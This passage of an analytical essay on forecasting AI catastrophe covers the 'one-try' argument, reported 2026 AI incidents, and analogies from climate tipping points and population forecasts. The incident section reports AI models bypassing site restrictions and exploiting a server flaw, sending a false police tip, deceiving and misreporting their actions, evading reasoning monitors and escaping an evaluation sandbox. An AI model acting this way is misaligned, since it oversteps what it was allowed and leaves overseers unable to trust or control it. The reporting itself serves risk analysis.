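Developers can measure how often a method carries over from one model to the next. If a method has survived ten upgrades in a row, its chance of surviving the eleventh is 11 in 12 by Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record. But this estimate depends on the next upgrade being similar to the earlier ones, and according to the one-try argument, the upgrade to a dangerous AI would not be. Smaller upgrades help if methods fail because ability has grown too much since the last test, but they help much less if methods fail because the AI can now win, since even a small upgrade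 could take it past that point.

Ordinary upgrades already cause difficulties. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain kinds of advanced training. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI ability. This is a reason to doubt that *s* is close to 100%, but not a reason to think it is close to zero.

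### Response times in 2026

During 2026, AI companies repeatedly found their own systems doing things nobody had authorised. These incidents are evidence about how long people take to respond, but none was the decisive test, because the AI involved could not take over the world and people could still investigate afterwards.

In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model that received an error from a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in the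 university's server and exploited the flaw to run the calculations there.

On 18 July, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working on example tasks. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it did not harm the investigation. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 8 October, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

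The correction clearly came late in this case. Anthropic had a record of what Claude did, and judged from it that the model had been producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. An AI that hid what it had done would presumably have been harder to catch, but a more harmful action might have been noticed sooner.

OpenAI responded faster to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October but shelved in late September after internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. This is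 an example of successful correction, because OpenAI found the faults and acted on them before release.

The later model did not fix everything. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and announced it in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to OpenAI's accompanying safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the previous Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Developers therefore face a milder version of the problem with Bob, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in real use.

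OpenAI also had to strengthen its containment more than once. In July, its AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI announced it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding off on its largest planned training run. Digital Trends reports that in a separate incident, an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped that training run and paused similar work.

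By November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI can also stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Such a switch removes nearly all the delay after someone notices a problem, but it would have made little difference in the case of the Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic took 72 days to notice.

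OpenAI says that its stricter requirements slow its releases. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. These delays show that companies sometimes slow down to gain time for correction, even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, but not that every company would do so, or for how long.

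On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the plan, set out in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its AI passed each threshold, and the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the AI. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI must make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

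The proposed limits are not yet in force, so they don't show whether correction is working or lagging. If companies kept to a limit below the level at which AI could take over, they would postpone the decisive test for as long as the limit held. But nobody knows what that level is. Altman and Brockman favour using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If Collier is right that a takeover also depends on the defenders, no score for the AI alone can identify that level.

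## Whether crossing a threshold is final: evidence from climate tipping points

To cap their AI's ability, companies would need to know which level is dangerous and what happens beyond it. Climate scientists have studied both questions for ice sheets, forests and ocean currents, and they can examine how fast a system changes separately from whether the change is permanent. They have found that a system can return to its old state after crossing its threshold if it responds slowly and people bring the temperature down soon enough.

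*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) defines a climate tipping point as a level of warming beyond which change in part of the climate system becomes self-perpetuating. For example, as the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it further.

### Why collapse is not immediate

The simplest equation with a tipping point is

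dx/dt = μ + x²

Here *x* is the state of the system, such as how far an ocean current has weakened, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The parameter μ is the pressure on the system, such as warming, scaled so that the threshold is at zero.

Suppose μ is −0.01 and time is in years. The system can then stay still at two values of *x*, −0.1 and 0.1. Its normal state is −0.1, and it returns there after a small disturbance. If something pushes it beyond 0.1, it moves away faster and faster, which represents collapse. As μ rises, the two values get closer, and at μ = 0 they merge. When μ is above zero, the system cannot stay still at any value of *x*, so if μ stays there, collapse is certain.

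But if μ jumps to 0.01, the system still takes about 24 years to collapse completely. For the first 20 years it stays within 0.4 of its normal state, and nearly all the visible change comes in the last few. If μ rises only to 0.0001, collapse takes about 300 years.

During that time people can still bring μ back down. If they return it to −0.01 after ten years, *x* has reached only about 0.02, and the system goes back to normal. If they wait 16 years, *x* has passed 0.1, and the system collapses even though μ is below the threshold again. The point of no return comes almost 16 years after the threshold is crossed and about eight years before the collapse is complete. If people lowered μ further, to −0.04, they would have about 19 years.

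### How far and how long a system can overshoot

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out when a system recovers from a pressure that rises past its threshold and falls back smoothly. It recovers if the peak excess, multiplied by the square of the time above the threshold, stays below a constant. An ice sheet or ocean current that could withstand an excess of 0.5°C for 40 years could therefore withstand about 2°C for 20 years, because 0.5 × 40² and 2 × 20² both equal 800.

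The constant depends on how slowly the system responds. In *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (2021), Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues write the condition as

χ < 16τ² ÷ *t*²

where *t* is the time above the threshold and τ is the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance. The excess, χ, is a multiple of the distance between the threshold and the temperature at which warming finally settles. Suppose the threshold is 2°C, warming settles at 1.5°C and τ is ten years. An excess of 0.5°C makes χ equal to 1, so it can last up to 40 years, while an excess of 2°C can last up to 20. With a τ of 100 years, the limits are 400 and 200 years.

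Ritchie and his co-authors tested the formula on simple models of two slow systems, an ice cap and the Atlantic overturning circulation, and two fast ones, the Amazon rainforest and the Indian monsoon. They gave the Atlantic model a threshold of 4°C. The circulation collapsed and did not recover when warming exceeded this threshold by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. When warming exceeded it by 2°C but settled within 1,150 years, the circulation weakened sharply and then recovered, because the warming spent less time above the threshold.

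Under the same path of warming, one system can also survive while another collapses. If warming peaks at 3.5°C and returns to 1.5°C after 350 years, the model ice cap disappears, but the forest survives because its threshold is higher than the peak. If warming peaks at 5°C and returns within 120 years, the ice cap survives and the forest dies back. The fast systems can stay above their thresholds for only a few decades, or even a few years, without tipping.

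These results undermine the idea that crossing a threshold settles the outcome, but they do not show that crossing one is safe. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that cooling the planet by 3.5°C in little more than a century may be beyond any available technology. Their models are also very simple and treat each system separately, although the collapse of one could push another towards its threshold. Peter Cox, a co-author of the study, told Mongabay (2021) that there is "always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Steven Lade, another researcher, worried that people would misread the study as permission to wait for a century.

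### Collapse without crossing the threshold

A system can also collapse while the pressure on it stays below the threshold. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) distinguishes tipping at a threshold from tipping caused by random disturbances and tipping caused by the speed of change.

In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) analysed how a system can tip because conditions change too fast, which is now called rate-induced tipping. Warming moves the state in which a system would come to rest, and the system follows with a delay. If the resting state moves too fast, the system falls too far behind to catch up. Similarly, a person can carry a full cup of coffee across any room at a slow walk but will spill it by jerking it a few centimetres.

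Suppose a system closes a tenth of the gap to its resting state each year and collapses if the gap exceeds 15 units. If the resting state moves by one unit a year, the gap never exceeds 10 and the system survives. At two units a year, the gap passes 15 after about 14 years and the system collapses. The system therefore survives a total shift of 30 units over 30 years, but not over 15. A forecaster who expects this kind of collapse needs evidence about the pace of the shift as well as its size.

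Random disturbances can push a system over a threshold even if the pressure stays constant just below it, so there is again a hazard rate, with a constant chance of crossing each year. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives a formula for the average wait before crossing, which falls extremely steeply near the threshold. In the paper's model of the Atlantic, the average wait is hundreds of thousands of years when a little under half the original distance to the threshold remains, but only about 50 years when 15% remains. An almost constant hazard can therefore become serious without a jump in the pressure.

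### Ice sheets and the Atlantic circulation

Armstrong McKay and colleagues combined evidence from past climates, observations and models to estimate a threshold and a timescale for each system, with wide ranges.

| System | Threshold, in warming since pre-industrial times | Time to collapse once tipping begins |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3°C) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
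| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3°C) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8°C) | 50 years (15–300) |

The Earth Commission's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022) reported that the world was already at risk of passing five tipping points, with warming then at about 1.1°C. Later evidence has made the ice sheets look more vulnerable. In a 2025 review, *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, Chris Stokes and colleagues concluded that even 1.2°C, if it lasted, would probably raise the sea by several metres over the coming centuries, and suggested that a safe level might be 1°C or lower.

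The complete loss of an ice sheet can become unavoidable long before anyone could tell by looking at it. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres. Spread evenly over 10,000 years, that is 0.7 millimetres a year, or about 6 centimetres in an 85-year lifetime. A person on the coast could not tell the start of a complete loss from a small, temporary one.

The slow pace of the process also means that a loss that looks inevitable may not be. An ice sheet that takes thousands of years to melt would still be mostly intact after two or three centuries, and according to the overshoot law, people might save it by cooling the planet in that time. But the temperature stays roughly level for centuries after emissions stop, so people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air on an enormous scale. A forecast that Greenland's ice will melt is therefore also a forecast about what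 people will do.

The best estimate is that the Atlantic circulation would take 50 years to collapse, which leaves far less time than the centuries in the simple model of Ritchie and his co-authors. Direct measurements may not give a warning in time. Scientists have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, and they need at least 29 to 67 years of such data to detect a decline with 90% confidence, according to a study cited in *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations and their predictability*. That puts the earliest reliable detection between 2033 and 2071.

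### Methane under the seabed

Methane hydrate is an ice-like solid that holds methane in seabed sediments and frozen ground. Warming can melt it and release the methane, a strong greenhouse gas, which could cause more warming and more melting. Some scientists therefore feared a sudden catastrophe. In a 2013 article in *Nature*, Gail Whiteman, Chris Hope and Peter Wadhams estimated that a release of 50 billion tonnes of methane from the seabed north of Siberia between 2015 and 2025 would cost 60 trillion dollars.

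The atmosphere contains only about 5 billion tonnes of methane in total, so a release on that scale would have been unmistakable, and none occurred. David Archer's 2007 review, *Methane hydrate stability and anthropogenic climate change*, had already given good reasons to doubt that one would. Most hydrate lies so deep in the sediment that heat from the surface would take thousands of years to melt it. Archer expected a chronic release rather than a catastrophic one, though he thought hydrates could conceivably end up releasing as much carbon as people do by burning fossil fuels.

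The speed of the release matters even though nobody could put the methane back, because methane lasts only about ten years in the air before most of it turns into carbon dioxide, a much weaker greenhouse gas. If 50 billion tonnes were released steadily over ten years, the air would hold about 32 billion tonnes of it at the end. If the same amount were released over a thousand years, the air would never hold more than about half a billion tonnes, roughly a sixtieth as much. A very large release would also make methane last longer, which would widen the difference.

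Other evidence suggests that the feedback loop between warming and methane hydrates is weak. Carolyn Ruppel and John Kessler's 2017 review, *The interaction of climate change and methane hydrates*, found that hydrates are probably already melting in some places. But sediment and seawater take up much of the methane before it reaches the atmosphere, and the review found no conclusive proof that methane from hydrates was getting there. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC judged it very unlikely that hydrates would noticeably add to emissions this century.

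None of these scientists denied that warming could release methane or that methane causes warming. They lowered their confidence in a sudden catastrophe because the feedback loop is slow and loses much of its output in each cycle. Evidence that the loop is slow would have been enough on its own to reject the ten-year scenario, but not Archer's much longer one.

### A date for the Atlantic collapse

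Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from the past about when the Atlantic circulation might cross a tipping point. The circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks and the current weakens. The weaker current brings less salt from the south, which makes the northern water lighter still.

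The Ditlevsens tried to predict when this loop would take over. Since direct measurements are so recent, they used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in a part of the North Atlantic affected by the current, and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of general warming. A system near a threshold should recover more slowly from disturbances, so they looked for two signs of this: larger fluctuations, and a closer resemblance between each month's value and the previous month's.

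They found both signs, and fitted an equation much like dx/dt = μ + x², with random disturbances added and a pressure that had been rising at a steady rate since 1924. Their corrected estimate for the collapse is 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. The interval first published was 2025 to 2095, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024), in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, explain that a coding error had shifted the estimate by eight years. Subtracting the global average once instead of twice moves the estimate to 2123.

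A larger problem is that the equation always contains a tipping point. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on artificial data from a system that cannot tip, and it still gave a tipping date every time. When they applied it to the Atlantic with other temperature records and other ways of inferring the current's strength, the dates ranged from 2050 to infinity.

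Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, replaced the equation with one that allows a tipping point without requiring it. The new equation fitted the same temperatures at least as well, and in its best fit the Atlantic current weakens smoothly without collapsing. They then used this equation to generate artificial histories that end without a collapse, and ran the original method on them. It typically predicted a collapse in the middle of this century, as it had for the real Atlantic.

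Even if the original equation is right, the interval is too narrow. For some possible parameter values, the 95% intervals calculated this way almost never contained the true date. The Ditlevsens had also added a penalty that steered the fit away from late dates. Without that penalty, and with an improved calculation, the interval runs from 2042 to 5108.

This objection counts strongly against the predicted date but much less against the danger of a collapse. Morr and colleagues do not dispute that the current could collapse or that it has already become less stable. Ben-Yami and colleagues explain that detecting a loss of stability requires only comparing the present with the past, while dating a collapse requires assumptions about the future, including whether a collapse will happen at all.

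If someone gives the Ditlevsens' model a 30% chance of being right, its roughly 97% chance of collapse by 2109 contributes about 29 percentage points to that person's forecast. Any further probability has to come from other models. A narrow interval can therefore look like near-certainty even though the main uncertainty is which equation to use.

### What newer models show

Physical models of the ocean do not assume a tipping point, but they also disagree. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a complex climate model until the circulation collapsed. They found a warning sign in the transport of fresh water at the Atlantic's southern edge, and concluded from observation-based estimates that the real circulation is heading towards tipping. *Reconciled warning signals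 in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports that the circulation loses stability in both observations and models, but the models match the observed loss only when simulated warming exceeds the Paris Agreement limits. If the circulation is too stable in the models, the real one could tip much earlier than it does in simulations.

By contrast, the newest modelling suggests that even a severe weakening of the Atlantic overturning current can be reversed. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* (Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues, 2026) simulated very high emissions until 2300, by which time the planet had warmed by almost 11°C, and included a large flow of meltwater from Greenland, which most models leave out. The current fell from about 17 million cubic metres a second to about 3.5 million,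 close to a common definition of collapse, but it weakened in proportion to total emissions, without a sudden drop. When the researchers instead lowered carbon dioxide by 1% a year for 170 years, starting in 2250, and stopped the extra meltwater, the current recovered fully within about 50 years of the end of the reduction. In an earlier comparison without the extra meltwater, it recovered in seven of eight models.

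These results come mainly from one model, and other work is less reassuring about how far the current would weaken. Drijfhout et al. (2025) found that the northern, deep part of the circulation shut down after 2100 in every model they examined under very high emissions. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) raises the possibility that collapses in simulations are temporary responses rather than shifts to a second stable state. If so, predictions that the circulation will shut down and that it will later recover could both be correct.

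Mehling and colleagues call the change reversible because the current recovers within a few centuries after emissions end. But it would not be reversible for someone born in northern Europe in 2200, who would live their whole life with a severely weakened current even if it recovered by 2470. Recovery would also require carbon dioxide to fall for 170 years at a rate that nobody knows how to achieve.

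### Where the comparison with climate holds

In any field, a method that assumes an event will happen cannot provide evidence that it will, however well it fits the past. A formula for AI progress that always reaches infinity on some date has this problem. It would support a forecast of an intelligence explosion only if it fit the data clearly better than a formula that allows progress to level off.

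The overshoot law depends much more on physics. It requires a pressure that people can reduce, a system that returns to normal once they do, and a known recovery time. An ice sheet meets the first two conditions, at least in principle, since it doesn't stop people from removing carbon dioxide. An AI that had taken control would presumably prevent people from reducing its power. This is why, in the one-try argument, crossing that threshold is final at any pace, and the climate results don't contradict this.

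Gradual disempowerment is closer to the climate case. A country that depended too heavily on AI for a short time might suffer no lasting damage if its citizens could still retrain workers and take back decisions. A milder dependence lasting several generations might be permanent, because nobody would remember how to do the work. Slow change would then carry its own danger. But nobody has measured how quickly a society recovers its skills or institutions after relying on AI, so there is no value of τ to put into the formula.

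Scientists can be confident that Greenland would lose its ice under strong, lasting warming, even if they don't know in which century. They understand how ice melts, and they have evidence that the ice sheet shrank greatly in past warm periods. Yudkowsky and Soares claim the same kind of confidence about superintelligence, predicting the outcome but not the date. They have a theory of why it would be fatal, but no earlier cases to check it against.

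## Whether a feedback loop keeps its speed: evidence from population forecasts

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Their formula for the world's population fitted two thousand years of estimates and reaches infinity in late 2026. On 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive, and many governments were worried about falling birth rates.

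The authors had measured the pace of a feedback loop well. For about thirty years after they published, the population was slightly above their curve. But its growth rate had stopped rising by the mid-1960s, so the population was bound to fall below the curve unless the growth rate started rising again.

### How a population can reach infinity on a date

Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food as they multiply, so their growth slows and their numbers level off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger human population can cooperate on a larger scale, protect itself better from nature and invent ways to feed itself, so its growth rate should rise with its size.

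If N is the number of people, they assumed that the growth rate per person is

a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to estimate from history. The number of people added each year is the growth rate times N, so

dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

The case k = 1 is the easiest to follow, and it is close to what they found. A population that doubles then also doubles its growth rate. The solution of the equation is that 1/N falls by the same amount every year. Anything positive that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite. For any positive k, the solution is

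N = K ÷ (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is that date and K is another constant. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. Exponential growth never does it. A population that grows by 2% a year forever will pass any number you care to name, but it is finite on every date.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fits a curve to 24 independent estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit has a t₀ of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, a k of 0.990 and a K of 179 billion. The curve typically differs from the estimates by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the population on the curve is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀.

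The forecast date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, and pointed to the forecast's margin of 5.5 years (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

On this curve the population doubles in a fixed share of the time remaining:

1 − 2^(−1/k) = 1 − 2^(−1/0.99) ≈ 0.50

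At the start of 1960 there were 67 years left, so the population would double by 1993, and again by 2010, 2018 and 2022. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so another can always fit before the end. By the middle of 2025 the population would be about 130 billion and would have to double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy.

It was clear before 2025 that the formula must break down at some point. According to TIME (1960), von Foerster himself did not believe that the human population would really become infinite. He wanted to show that any population whose growth keeps accelerating is heading for trouble.

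### Thirty years of misleading agreement

World population growth peaked in 1963. The peak rate was 2.3% a year according to Our World in Data and 2.1% according to the World Bank series that FRED's *Population Growth for World* reproduces. The table compares the curve at the start of each year with the actual mid-year population. The later figures come from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024), an online table whose total for 2024 agrees with the UN's.

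| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.9 billion | 3.2 billion | 1.6% | 2.1–2.3% |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 5.6 billion | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion | 34% | 0.9% |

In 1993 the population almost exactly matched the formula's prediction, but it was growing at half the speed the formula required. Fast growth in the 1960s had put it ahead of the curve, and that lead took three decades to disappear. *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 follow-up article by Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was accurate, even though growth had been slowing for more than twenty years.

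The growth rate would have given a much earlier warning than the population did. Between 1963 and 1970 the population rose by about 15%, so the formula required the growth rate to rise by about 15% too, from 2.1% to 2.4%. In the World Bank series it was still 2.1% in 1970. Seven years of data can mislead, but the growth rate tested the assumption that made the curve shoot upwards, whereas the total population mostly reflected past growth.

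Demographers attacked the forecast at once. In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). The forecast did fail, but it took longer to show this than Dorn predicted.

### Why the acceleration stopped

The 1960 paper attributed faster population growth to better cooperation. The economic demographer Dean Spears gives a narrower explanation in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Families were not having many more children than before, but sanitation, better food and the germ theory of disease kept more of them alive.

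Falling child deaths can speed up population growth only up to a limit. Suppose every couple has six children. If two survive to become parents, the population holds steady. If all six survive, it triples in a generation, and further medical progress in childhood cannot make it grow faster. Parents who expect their children to live also tend to have fewer, so the fall in child deaths that sped up growth later helped to slow it.

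Other changes also lowered birth rates. Children could work on a farm, but in a city they cost their parents money. Women gained education, paid jobs and contraception. *World Population Growth Rates* also mentions later marriage. The average number of children per woman fell from over 5 in the 1960s to 2.3, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024).

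Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could do it to within about 10. All these predictions assume the same formula, so the shrinking error shows only that the formula kept fitting the past. Like the Ditlevsens' interval for the Atlantic circulation, the margin of 5.5 years does not account for the chance that the equation is wrong.

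When run backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper suggests that its assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past, but does not consider that the assumption might also stop holding in the near future.

With the better data now available, the formula fits a shorter period. Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth followed this pattern only from about 1700, on a curve that would have reached infinity in 2030. He links the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian news agency APA that the model fits extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026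 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. So the formula, which was thought to have held for two thousand years, described only about three centuries of unusual conditions.

Forecasters now disagree about when the world's population will peak and how high. In 2013 the UN gave a roughly 30% chance that population growth would end this century. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) raised this to 80% and put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They think world fertility may have dropped below replacement level, the number of births that keeps a population steady in the long run, for the first time in 2026.

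Yakovenko's new curve peaks around 2030. That looks much too early, since the world was still adding about 70 million people a year in 2024, and his curve, like von Foerster's, extrapolates from past population totals. But a forecast of long decline also assumes that whatever is lowering fertility will persist. The demographer Peter McDonald doubts that anyone can predict fertility more than about ten years ahead, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

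### A forecast with an "if" in it

The article's subtitle makes the forecast conditional: the population heads for infinity only if growth continues as it had for the previous two thousand years. Its authors then explained how to make sure that it didn't. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", by analogy with a thermostat, that would hold the population at a chosen level by controlling births. In 1960 this meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one suggestion. (TIME noted that von Foerster was the father of three.)

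The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). So the change that von Foerster's article called for has happened, although no central control brought it about. When the forecast date arrived, Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the article, whose last page is about getting people to do that.

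It is harder to tell how seriously von Foerster and his coauthors meant the forecast or their proposal for population control. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, a history based on von Foerster's papers, describes him as a trained magician who worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. In drafts, he wrote that humanity would "choke" to death, before settling on "squeezed". He defended the forecast with apparent seriousness in letters to *Science* and never wrote about population again. MacEachern finds the proposal so vague that it could have meant anything from better access to contraception to coercion.

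The authors made one confident, unconditional prediction, that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations, as it had for the previous hundred. Two generations later, that prediction has held up far better than the forecasts of mass starvation that followed it.

The halving of the birth rate also shows how long a response can take to work. The population's growth rate peaked in 1963, but the population has more than doubled since, because the large generations already born went on to have children. The UN expects this momentum to account for 79% of the growth between 2024 and 2054, or about 1.4 billion people. If there had been a fatal limit at six billion, the population would still have crossed it in about 1998, even though people started having smaller families in the 1960s.

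The doomsday curve reaches six billion in early 1996, only two or three years before the real population did. A feedback loop is dangerous if it keeps accelerating long enough to cause harm, even if it slows down later. The same measured pace can therefore support a forecast about a nearby threshold but be useless for a distant one.

### Ehrlich's famines

*The Population Bomb*, the 1968 bestseller that the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote with his wife, Anne, predicted the starvation that von Foerster had ruled out. It opens with the claim that the battle to feed humanity is over and that hundreds of millions of people will starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Ehrlich also could not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980.

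Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, but far fewer than Ehrlich had forecast. India had over 150 million more people in 1980 than in 1968 and was growing nearly all of its own grain. Plant breeders had developed short-stemmed wheat that could carry a heavy head without falling over, which let farmers use much more fertiliser. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, so the change was already under way when the book came out.

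Ehrlich got the pace of population growth about right, but he wrongly assumed that food production could not respond fast enough to match it. World population grew by about 2% a year in the late 1960s, while India's wheat harvest grew by about 10% a year.

In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), the Ehrlichs conceded that the scenarios in *The Population Bomb* were far off, especially in their timing, and said they had underestimated the resilience of the world system. They pointed out that the book had described the scenarios as stories to help readers think and had said that none would come true as written. They also thought the book's most serious flaw was too much optimism about the future. When a predicted date passes, forecasters often say they were right but early.

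The part about scenarios is a fair defence of the scenarios, but it doesn't cover the opening of the book, which gives a decade and a death toll as fact and says that no programme could prevent the deaths. That last claim made the forecast unconditional, and Ehrlich had the least evidence for it.

### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket cost more than $1,000 in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

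Simon, like von Foerster, believed that more people would mean more inventions. Von Foerster concluded that the population would grow ever faster, while Simon concluded that resources would become more plentiful. Simon expected scarcity to correct itself, because high prices make people look for new deposits, waste less and find substitutes. Some of this happened in the 1980s, when aluminium displaced tin in packaging and glass fibre began to replace copper in telephone cables.

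But the bet began near the top of a commodity boom, just before a deep recession. According to Paul Sabin's *The Bet* (2013), a history of the wager, economists later checked every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won in more than 60% of them.

One decade of metal prices is weak evidence for either man's theory. Suppose Simon had a 60% chance of winning if his own theory was right and a 30% chance if Ehrlich's was. Simon's win should then only double the odds that his theory is the better one. Someone who thought Ehrlich four times as likely as Simon to be right before the bet should still have thought him twice as likely afterwards. Ehrlich's failed famine forecast is much stronger evidence against him, because his theory almost ruled out a decade without mass starvation.

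### What a measured pace can support

As with Fermi's reactor, a feedback loop's measured speed is a guide to its future speed only while the conditions behind it last. Falling child mortality sped up population growth, but it could not fall below zero. Large families kept growth high, but parents could decide to have fewer children. The 24 population totals did not show either limit, though anyone with separate records of births and deaths could have looked for both. Some researchers use a similar equation for AI research, with AI systems in place of people, and they too need to check whether the conditions behind the growth will last.

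A single famous failure gives no reason to expect every feedback loop to slow down before it does harm, and it is a poor guide to how often such forecasts fail. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, compiled about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, most of which named God as the destroyer. Their failure is almost no evidence about forecasts that start from a measured process. Also, nobody could have compiled the list if a prediction of extinction had come true.

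### Whether the warnings changed the outcome

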